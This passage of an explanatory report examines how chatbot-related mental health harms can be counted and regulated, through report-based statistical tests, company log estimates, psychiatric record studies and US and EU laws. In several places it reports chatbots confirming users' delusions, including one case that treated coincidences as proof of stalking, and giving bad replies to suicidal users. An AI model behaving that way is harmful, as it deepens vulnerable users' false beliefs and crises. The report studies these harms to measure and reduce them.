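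One of these works like a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, and the registry wants to know whether that group sends more than 20% of the reports. The registry starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.8 for each report from the group, and multiplies it by 0.8 for each report from anyone else. If the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, the stake does not grow on average (0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1), and its chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. A registry that tracked ten groups could raise an alarm whenever any stake reached 100 and keep the total chance of a false alarm below 10%. If the group in this example sent half the reports, its stake would typically reach 100 after about 25 reports in total. Dai and colleagues' version also adjusts the size of the bets as reports arrive.

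Dai and colleagues tried their tests on reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. The betting test, set to detect groups over-represented by a factor of more than 2, identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Both findings agree with what later studies established. However, the researchers knew in hindsight which side effect to examine, while a real registry would have to decide which of its many reported harms to test.

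Their second trial used US mortgage applications from 2019. The harm was a refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income, and Dai and colleagues divided applicants into 115 groups by race, age and sex. The data included no reports, so they simulated some under different assumptions about who would complain. With the threshold for over-representation set at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports to identify a first group when wrongly refused applicants were the most likely to report, and 403 when they were the least likely. The actual risk in the groups it identified averaged 1.70 and 1.65 times the overall rate, respectively.

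Worse reporting led to faster alarms because some groups were over-represented after sending many complaints that did not reflect the harm in question. A less cautious test was affected more. In one setting, it raised the alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it identified had an average risk only 1.05 times the overall rate. If a chatbot registry used such a test, a group that merely complained more could attract most of the attention.

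### How vaccine monitoring does it

Sequential tests were already in routine use for vaccines. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe the Vaccine Safety Datalink, in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyses health records every week. The analysts know how many people have had the vaccine and how often the illness normally occurs, so they can calculate how many cases to expect. If they expect μ cases and observe a larger number *c*, the strength of the evidence is:

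(μ − *c*) + *c* × ln(*c* / μ)

An alarm is raised when this number passes a threshold that allows for repeated testing. With 5 cases expected and 12 observed, the number is about 3.5. If monitoring will continue until 20 cases would be expected, with a 5% total chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 3.63, so there is no alarm. But if the analysts decide in advance never to raise an alarm on fewer than three cases, the threshold falls to 3.29 and the same 12 cases trigger one. Ruling out alarms based on one or two early cases makes the test more sensitive later. A single test at the point where 5 cases were expected would have needed just 10 observed cases, because it would not have to allow for weekly testing.

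A chatbot registry could use the same rule about a minimum number of cases, but it has no comparable way to calculate the expected number from voluntary reports alone. It would also have to deal with bias. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022) used health records from the 2009–10 swine flu vaccination campaign to test 93 conditions that the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe. When they compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year, many of these conditions wrongly appeared to be linked to the vaccine. Correcting for this bias changed the results more than correcting for repeated looks at the data.

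Something similar might help with Dai and colleagues' assumption about who reports. A service outage affects everyone using a chatbot at the time, whatever their age. If people under 25 made up 20% of those users but 40% of the people who complained about the outage, they would seem to report about twice as readily as average. The registry could then halve their over-representation among reports of delusions, from 2.5 to 1.25. The correction would be rough, because someone who complains about an outage may never tell anyone about a delusion.

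## Do conversation logs and health records give better evidence than voluntary reports?

Voluntary reports cannot give a rate of harm because they miss most cases and don't show how many people used the chatbot. Active surveillance deals with both problems by searching the records of everyone in a chosen population, whether or not anyone has complained.

### How medicine searches records

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which runs the weekly vaccine checks mentioned earlier, began in 1990. It uses the records of several large health organisations. These records show who the members are, which vaccines they had and on which day, and whether they later saw a doctor or went to hospital.

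In 2008 the system's weekly checks flagged an injection that combined the measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccines. Researchers then compared about 83,000 one-year-olds who had the combined injection with about 376,000 who had the chickenpox vaccine separately from the other three on the same day. Seizures with fever were about twice as common 7 to 10 days after the combined injection, which meant roughly one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. Voluntary reports could hardly have established this, because a few per cent of small children have a seizure with a fever anyway.

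The FDA's Sentinel system does similar work for medicines, using the records of insurers and healthcare providers. Congress told the FDA in 2007 to develop such a system. The insurers and providers convert their records to a common format but keep them on their own computers. The FDA sends each of them the same program to run, and they send back summary results, so the system doesn't need a central database of named patients.

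A pilot version of Sentinel helped the FDA investigate dabigatran, a blood thinner that went on sale in the United States in 2010. The agency soon received far more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for the older drug warfarin. But doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they seldom reported it. When the FDA checked the records in 2012, new users of dabigatran did not seem to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. A larger FDA study in 2014, which adjusted for more of the differences between patients, found fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran, but more bleeding in the stomach and gut. The records had corrected a misleading impression from the reports, but the first analysis of them had not shown the additional stomach and gut bleeding.

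### What a chatbot company knows

A pharmacy's records show that a patient collected her tablets, but not that she took them. A chatbot company has the time of every message, the model version that answered it and the number of active accounts. It therefore has an exact record of exposure and a denominator, which drug regulators struggle to get, but it usually doesn't know what happened to the user.

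| Source | Chatbot use | Harm to the person | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | As the reporter remembers it | As the reporter describes it | None |
| Company logs | Nearly complete, for one company's products | Only what the user types | All active accounts |
| Health records | Only if a clinician wrote it down | Diagnoses, admissions and deaths | All patients of the service |
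| Logs linked to health records | Nearly complete | Diagnoses, admissions and deaths | Everyone in both sets of records |

Logs can also reveal harms that users would never report. A user who enjoys being told he is a prophet, for example, has no reason to complain. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that might distort their beliefs or choices than to conversations in general.

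### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the best-known figures from a company's logs. OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, had clinicians review the definitions, and used them to estimate how often such conversations occur.

| What OpenAI looked for | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
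| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Using the total of more than 800 million weekly users at the time, the technology newsletter Platformer calculated that the first figure represented about 560,000 people. The other two represented about 1.2 million each. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

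These are counts of people who showed signs of a problem, and most of them may have had it before they used ChatGPT. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, more than four times OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania combined. OpenAI's figure is therefore no evidence that ChatGPT makes people psychotic. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe, because many people with schizophrenia would show no sign of it in an ordinary request, such as asking for a recipe.

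A weekly figure is also hard to convert into a yearly one. The share of users affected over a year could range from 0.07%, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%), if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by following accounts over time, but the announcement gives only the weekly figure.

Small detection errors matter a great deal when cases are rare. Suppose that 0.07% is the share of users a detector flags, and that the detector catches 90% of true cases. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other users, the true share is about 0.067%, but if it wrongly flags 1 in 2,000, the true share is about 0.022%. Both detectors would be more than 99.9% accurate on healthy users, yet the first implies three times as many true cases as the second. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives and that its estimates may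 change substantially, but it gives no error rates.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in real conversations by 65% for psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. The announcement does not give the rates themselves. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave 20 times as many people receiving bad replies. OpenAI also set the definitions by which replies were judged unsatisfactory. The clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, so no detector could be checked against an undisputed standard.

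### What Anthropic has measured

Sharma and McCain, who were at Anthropic when they wrote their study, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They took a different approach from OpenAI's and looked for conversations in which the chatbot might distort the user's view of reality, make moral judgements for the user or take over personal decisions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

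About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or making up information. In one group of conversations, the chatbot treated glitches and coincidences as proof that the user was being stalked, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

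Anthropic's figure of 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence, because the two measure different things. OpenAI counted users whose messages suggested illness. For Anthropic's figure, Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot's replies could mislead the user, even if the user was well. A person with paranoia who got a careful answer would be in OpenAI's count but not in Anthropic's.

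Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%). The interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it doesn't account for errors by the model that rated the conversations. They regard the figure as a probable lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never report it in a conversation.

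The check on the model's ratings was fairly lenient. More than 95% were within one level of a human's on the four-level scale, but a model that answered "mild" every time would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Exact agreement on the severe cases would better show whether the 0.076% figure is right.

Results also depend on whether researchers count conversations or people. An earlier Anthropic study found that companionship and roleplay made up less than 0.5% of conversations, but a conversation that lasts for weeks counts the same as a request for a synonym. A newer Anthropic study started with 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. This stops heavy users from dominating the results but discards most of the information about them, and they are the people a study of delusions most needs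 to follow. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points to compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can develop without a single unsafe message. A company could look for the first two by checking when an account is active, without reading its conversations.

### The Danish psychiatric records

The main advantage of health records over company logs is that a clinician has seen the patient. The Danish study mentioned earlier, by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, searched the notes of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region from September 2022 to June 2025 and found 38 cases of apparent harm. Aarhus University's *New research* and Fortune (2026) both give the number of patients as nearly 54,000, which makes the rate about 1 in 1,400. Reiter gives 1.5 million people, close to the population of the whole region, which would make it about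 1 in 39,000. The first figure is correct, because the researchers searched only the notes of psychiatric patients.

Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes how the researchers searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT suggested at their request. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

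Delusions got worse in 11 of the 38 patients who seemed to have come to harm. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or questions about methods of self-injury, and five patients with eating disorders used a chatbot to fixate on calories. A few cases involved worsening mania or compulsive use by people with OCD.

The notes also described use that seemed constructive in 32 patients, such as understanding symptoms, talking through problems or feeling less lonely, and another 20 patients used chatbots for practical tasks. These counts are not good evidence that harm is slightly more common than benefit, because a psychiatrist is much more likely to write down that a chatbot encouraged a delusion than that it helped with a shopping list. The study also had no follow-up to show whether the constructive uses made anyone better.

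Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the study missed most users. If only a tenth of the 54,000 patients had tried one, that would be 5,400 people, but the notes mentioned chatbot use by 126. The search terms would also have missed notes that mentioned only Gemini or Replika. Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg, which is plausible, but the study cannot show how many cases it missed. He attributes part of the increase in mentions of harmful use over time to greater awareness among staff. Publicity distorts voluntary reports in the same way, and searching everyone's records removes this bias only if clinicians ask every patient the same question about chatbots.

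The Vanderbilt study found apparent harm in 0.013% of patients, about a fifth of the Danish rate of 0.07%. But Vanderbilt counted only psychosis, and its rate is much closer to that of the 11 Danish patients with worsening delusions, who were about 0.02% of those whose records were searched. Dolan (2026) reports the Vanderbilt findings under the headline *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, which is half justified. Two hospital systems have now found real cases, but neither asked enough patients to establish that such cases are rare.

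### Turning a worry into a question that can be counted

These studies are hard to compare because each counts something different. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes that analysts start with a precise question in a fixed form: for a given subject (S) with a given opportunity for harm (O), how many risk events (R) occur in a given time (T)? They would then estimate exposure and harm separately for two periods. If the evidence is so poor that the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they should give no answer.

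The framework's main example is the question of how many conversations in 2024 and in 2025 involved a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged these or failed to discourage them.

Incident databases were little help. A search of the OECD's monitor found 8 matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. The number of instances of harm in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, mainly because a couple of the 2025 entries covered large numbers of users or chatbots. One of those entries was based on OpenAI's own statistics.

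The researchers therefore built an estimate from other sources. They estimated that about 34 million Americans used chatbots each week in January 2024, rising to 243 million by December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these people had a relevant conversation each week, as OpenAI had estimated for ChatGPT. Based on OpenAI's test results, they assumed that replies were bad in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% during August and September, and 8% after that.

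| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The framework labels this pattern "mitigating" because the risk per conversation fell even though the total number of bad replies grew. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave that label a 59% probability. They gave 10% to "escalating", meaning that the risk per conversation is also rising, and 32% to no clear classification.

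The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably far too high, because the percentages of bad replies come from tests that OpenAI deliberately filled with difficult conversations. OpenAI warns that the error rates in those tests do not represent ordinary use. The trend is more believable, since the exaggeration cancels out if it is by the same factor in both years. The last step, from 20% to 8%, is a fall of 60%, close to the 65% that OpenAI estimated for real conversations. The whole fall from 60% to 8%, a reduction of 87%, is more doubtful, because clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide found only 52% fewer bad replies.

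The example is still useful because its assumptions are visible. Anyone who doubts that 0.15% applies to Gemini can change that number and see how the result changes. Readers can't check a voluntary report, or a headline about a tenfold rise in incidents, in this way. But the example counts bad replies. To count injuries, we would have to ask something like how many adults who used a chatbot for more than two hours a day entered hospital with a first psychotic episode in the following year, and neither a company nor a hospital can answer that alone.

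### Linking logs to health records

When a troubled user stops writing, the log looks the same whether he has recovered, moved to another chatbot or died. Logs also split one person's use across accounts. Someone might use ChatGPT at work, a second ChatGPT account at home and Character.AI at night, and each account's log would look like moderate use by a different person.

Linking chatbot logs to health records would add the missing health outcomes. Volunteers could list all the chatbot accounts they use and agree to have them matched to their medical records. A trusted body would make the match, replace names with codes, and let researchers analyse the combined data on a secure computer that releases only totals. Danish researchers have combined survey answers about ChatGPT use with national registers, so the health side of the linkage is feasible where such registers exist. *Substance-induced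 manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* also calls for studies that follow whole populations over time.

Such a study would need many volunteers. At 27 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 people a year, a million users with linked records would have about 270 a year. If a tenth of them were heavy users and chatbots had no effect, heavy users would have about 27 of those episodes. If heavy use doubled the risk, they would have about 54, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. With 20,000 volunteers, the expected numbers would be about 0.5 and 1, too small to show whether the risk had doubled.

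Even a clear doubling might only mean that people in the early stages of psychosis use chatbots more. Researchers could ignore any use in the three months before diagnosis, but then they would miss delusions that develop over three weeks. A better method would be for a company to release a new model to a randomly chosen half of its users first. Illness could not explain who got it, so a difference in hospital admissions would be good evidence that the model was responsible. But this would require an enormous linked population. With ten million users in each half, about 100 people in each would have a first episode in two weeks, and only a rise of about 30% or more would be detectable.

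Sentinel's way of protecting privacy would not be enough for chatbots. An insurer usually has a patient's prescriptions and diagnoses in the same records, so it can run the FDA's analysis program by itself. With chatbots, the company has the conversation logs while the health service has the records of health outcomes, so somebody has to match individual people across the two.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) requires that nobody be able to match released data to information about the same person held elsewhere, so the company's current research tool can't be used to link conversations to health records. This is a sensible rule for published data, given what people tell chatbots. A linkage study would need separate consent and much tighter security, and it would still miss people who refuse to take part, probably including those who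 believe they are under surveillance.

### Who gets to look

Companies decide which of their figures to publish. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel objects that no independent source can corroborate them. A company could choose a flattering definition, change it after a bad month or publish nothing. OpenAI has released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026). But readers of such a report have to trust the company's detectors.

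Anthropic has gone furthest towards giving outsiders access to conversation logs. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes its pilot, in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. They could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Anthropic altered or withheld less than 5% of the categories. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

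None of the three groups studied psychiatric harm, and the method would need changes before anyone could use it for that. To protect privacy, the tool drops any category with too few users or conversations, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially. If 0.07% of 250,000 conversations involved possible psychosis, that would be 175 conversations. Dividing them by type of delusion and model version could easily leave categories too small for the tool to report. A study of rare harms would need a much larger sample, or a secure setting in which approved researchers could see results for small categories.

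The wording of the questions also affects the results. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and offers no way to answer "nothing", Claude will report a fault in every one. Anthropic warns researchers not to draw conclusions about harm from such questions, and it removed one set of results from the Oxford study because it suspected that a prompt was badly phrased. Detectors can also miss problems. In the test by Szoke and colleagues, the detector missed at least one problem in 16 of the 100 conversations and raised at least one false alarm in 7.

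Human readers could measure these errors, but there are too few of them, and their work intrudes on users' privacy. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages, including one member who felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

Donated conversations could help with part of this problem. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real chatbot conversations. Anthropic notes that public datasets lean towards casual use, so such collections are a poor basis for estimating how common a harm is. They would be more useful for testing the companies' detectors. Clinicians could label a few thousand donated conversations, including many from people who had been ill, and each company could run its detector on the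 same set and publish how many cases it missed and how many it flagged wrongly. Outsiders could then use those results to correct the company's published rates without reading anyone else's messages.

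## Which warnings and reporting duties does the law already impose on chatbots?

Some American states have new laws on companion chatbots that already require companies to display warnings. California's law will also require companies to report, from July 2027, how often their chatbots refer users to crisis services. The FDA has far more experience with warnings and safety reports, but it has little authority over a chatbot unless the maker intends it for a medical purpose.

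### Why intended use leaves most chatbots out

The FDA regulates software only as a medical device. The agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) quotes the legal definition, which covers products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. In most cases, the purpose a maker claims for its product therefore determines whether it is a device.

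Suppose three companies build apps on the same language model. The first sells its app as a treatment for depression, so the app is a device and needs the FDA's authorisation. The second sells its app as a way to relax and build good habits. Congress has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease from the definition of a device, so the FDA has no authority over this app. The third sells a general-purpose assistant and makes no health claims. A depressed user could have the same conversation with all three, but only the first company would have to tell the FDA if the user came to serious harm.

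The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes software that links a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases. The FDA could regulate this software but chooses not to if it is low-risk.

A general-purpose chatbot can remain outside the FDA's supervision even when many people use it as a therapist. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that this everyday use complicates the idea of intended use. Bupropion, by contrast, stays under FDA supervision even when a doctor prescribes it for an unapproved use, because its manufacturer sells it as a medicine.

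The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that the FDA could already go further. It discusses ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 and which can draw on a user's medical records. OpenAI states that the service is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but the FDA may also consider a product's design, how the company distributes it, and what the company knows about its use. The paper argues that OpenAI knows people will ask about a lingering cough, and that a product without safeguards against self-diagnosis is in effect designed for self-diagnosis.

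A disclaimer is therefore not a complete defence. Inferring an intended medical use from missing safeguards is less convincing, since by that reasoning a search engine could count as a medical device. The argument is much stronger for a service built around medical records than for ordinary ChatGPT. If the FDA accepted the argument, it would have to act against a product already in wide use or announce that it would not enforce the rules.

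### What the FDA has considered

The FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss AI devices for mental health. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding broadly available AI tools from the discussion. The advisers instead considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression.

The advisers also wanted clear ways for clinicians and patients to report adverse events, and monitoring for overuse, declining performance, and gradual expansion into unapproved uses.

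The advisers then considered three versions that people could get without a prescription. The first was for people already diagnosed with depression, the second would diagnose depression, and the third would diagnose and treat several conditions. The advisers thought each version was riskier than the one before, because diagnosis involves ruling out other illnesses and noticing suicidal thoughts, which they believed current systems could not do reliably. The third version, which they considered the riskiest, is the closest to how some people already use ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was outside the scope of the meeting.

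Members of the public disagreed about how far regulation should go. Sneha Dave, who runs the charity Generation Patient, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that existing rules were enough for low-risk products. Diana Zuckerman, a health researcher, thought the distinction between wellness and treatment was flawed because a user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that companies would use FDA authorisation to defend themselves when injured users sued.

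As of November 2026, no mental health chatbot had FDA authorisation, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* on chatbots and mental health notes that two companies have advertised an FDA designation for faster review, which does not guarantee approval. It also reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 sought mental health advice in 2025 from chatbots, which the FDA had not authorised for that purpose.

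The FDA is still working out how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it asked for comments, including on how to monitor these devices after sale (FDA, 2026), and by November it had received hundreds (Reuter, 2026). The consultation concerns medical devices, so it does not change how the law treats general-purpose chatbots.

### California's warning and yearly count

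California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Eichen and Leong think this definition is likely to include some general-purpose chatbots, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts continuing uncertainty about which products the law covers.

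California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to tell users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". This warning is the closest the law comes to a contraindication, but it would be a poor one on a drug label because it does not identify the minors at risk, describe the harm, or give any advice. The mother of a 15-year-old with an eating disorder could not tell whether the warning applied to her daughter.

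The law also requires companies to give notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services. From July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, giving the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describing their procedures. The reports may contain nothing else, so they will not cover deaths, delusions, complaints or the number of users. The office will publish the data.

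Readers could easily misinterpret the number of referrals. Suppose a chatbot's users express suicidal thoughts in 10,000 conversations a year. A detector that catches 60% of these and raises 1,000 false alarms would produce 7,000 referrals. If the company improved it to catch 90%, with the same number of false alarms, the company would report 10,000 referrals. The published figure would rise by 43%, although users were no more distressed and more of them had received help.

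A person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But a company that displays the notices and follows its procedures complies with the law, even if a user becomes psychotic after weeks of conversation.

### Adam's Law

California enacted a second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", in September 2026. It protects users under 18, and most of its duties start in July 2027. Companies must either determine each user's age or apply most of the child protections to everyone.

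The law sets default limits on children's use of chatbots that only a parent can change. The chatbot must not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and a child can use it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from flattering children excessively, encouraging disordered eating, or trying to diagnose or treat them. The ban on treatment has an exception for products that the FDA regulates as devices for that purpose, but no such product exists yet for mental health.

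Accounts of the reporting duties differ. Senator Padilla's office described a single mechanism overseen by the Attorney General, but the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, creates two:

- From July 2027, a company that allows children to use its chatbot must let third parties report child safety incidents directly to the company.
- By January 2028, the Attorney General must provide a way for consumers to complain about companion chatbots. This channel is not limited to harms to children.

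The law does not list what a report should contain. It also doesn't require the company to forward reports to the Attorney General, or anyone to analyse them or publish the results. Hundreds of parents could report the same problem without any official finding out. Only public prosecutors can enforce the duty to provide a reporting channel, although families can sue over harm from many other violations.

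If a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves "based on" the child's conversations with the chatbot, it must also notify a parent, if practicable, and keep for at least three years any conversation that indicates self-harm or a risk of it. This would preserve the evidence an assessor needs, but the company does not have to inform a regulator. "Based on" could mean either that the conversations revealed the harm or that they led to it.

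Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment covers severe psychological harm only if it is reasonably foreseeable and would affect "a reasonable child". A company might argue that this excludes harm that affects only children prone to psychosis. That reading would make the assessment much less useful for identifying contraindications, which are meant to protect people with such vulnerabilities.

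Independent audits must begin by 2029 and take place every two years. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, so many specialised companion services may not be audited before then. The Attorney General receives a summary and can request the full report if there is cause, but must keep that report confidential.

Under earlier drafts of the bill, the Attorney General would have published a yearly report on the audits, according to digests collected by CalMatters (2026). Researchers would also have had access to anonymised audit data, according to a June analysis by the California Legislature. The final law includes neither provision. Business groups had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it (California Chamber of Commerce, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026), but that does not establish why these provisions were dropped.

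### Other states and Congress

Legislatures across the United States introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws of twelve states, including SB 243 but not Adam's Law. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. All but New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors. Several also bar chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

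Oregon requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if a user remains suicidal after receiving crisis information. Connecticut prohibits companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions. This ban is closer to a contraindication than a warning is, because it keeps these chatbots away from a whole group.

The common requirements that Tobey and colleagues identify do not include a duty to report individual injuries, but states can act without one. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general brought what Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* calls the first enforcement action against a major companion chatbot provider. The allegations included that the chatbot gave minors unqualified mental health advice.

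Aldhalimi argues in *Governing AI for Mental Health* that such fragmented rules strengthen the case for a federal framework. Senators introduced two relevant bills in autumn 2025. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, require age checks, and make chatbots regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law, including for failure to warn. As introduced, neither bill would create a national system for reporting harm.

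In a report for the Congressional Research Service, Greene-Sanders (2026) lists other options, such as disclosure rules and prompts to take breaks. She also suggests Congress could fund long-term studies, because much of the evidence comes from short studies or from the companies. Federal action could also weaken state rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order authorising the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

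### Laws on serious AI incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents.

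But SB 53 defines an incident very narrowly. The definition includes injuries from stolen models or from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a danger, such as help with biological weapons or a major cyberattack, that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among ChatGPT's users by 1%, there would be about 810 extra deaths a year, based on the earlier calculation. SB 53 would probably not require reports of these deaths, because each would be a separate event involving one person.

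The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident much more broadly, to include one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health. The Act contains two relevant reporting duties. One applies to high-risk AI systems, such as some medical software, and has not yet taken effect. The other already requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

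A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives companies 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to mental or physical health. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report, much as it is for an adverse drug reaction. But companies can only report cases they learn of, and the Act does not require the reports to be published. A company might also argue that one user's psychosis falls outside the code, which is mainly about large-scale risks.

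### One case under each law

Suppose Ms. A, the 26-year-old who thought a chatbot had put her in touch with her dead brother, lived in California and became ill in 2028. The FDA would probably have no case to investigate, because ChatGPT is not sold as a medical device. SB 243's yearly report would include her only if the chatbot had referred her to a crisis service, and only as part of a total. Adam's Law would not give her its protections for children, but she could complain to the Attorney General. SB 53 would not apply.

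If she lived in France, the AI Act could require the company to report her week in hospital once it learned of the case. This is the strongest duty in any of these laws to report psychological harm to a single adult. A 15-year-old in California would have more protection before any harm occurred, and her parents could report the harm to the company, but the company would not have to report it to the state.

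| Law | Warning | Gatekeeping | Individual reports | Aggregate data | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law, for medical products only | Device label | FDA authorisation, sometimes a prescription | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Public database of reports | Recalls and court orders |
| SB 243 | AI notice; may not suit some minors | None for adults | None | Yearly number of crisis referrals | Lawsuits by injured people |
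| Adam's Law | AI notices and usage reminders for children | Age checks and parental controls | To the company; complaints to the Attorney General | Audit summaries, no count of injuries | Penalties, court orders, lawsuits |
| Other state companion laws | AI notice | Protections for minors in most states | Not a common requirement | Not a common requirement | Varies by state |
| SB 53 | None for users | None | Critical safety incidents only | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
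| EU AI Act | AI notice | Ban on some harmful manipulation | Serious incidents, from developers of the most capable models | No public count required | Fines; restriction or recall of a model |

### Free speech and compulsory warnings

A chatbot company could challenge a compulsory warning under the US First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people or companies express a message. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, the government has generally been able to require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information, provided the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome. Courts usually apply a stricter test to other compulsory statements.

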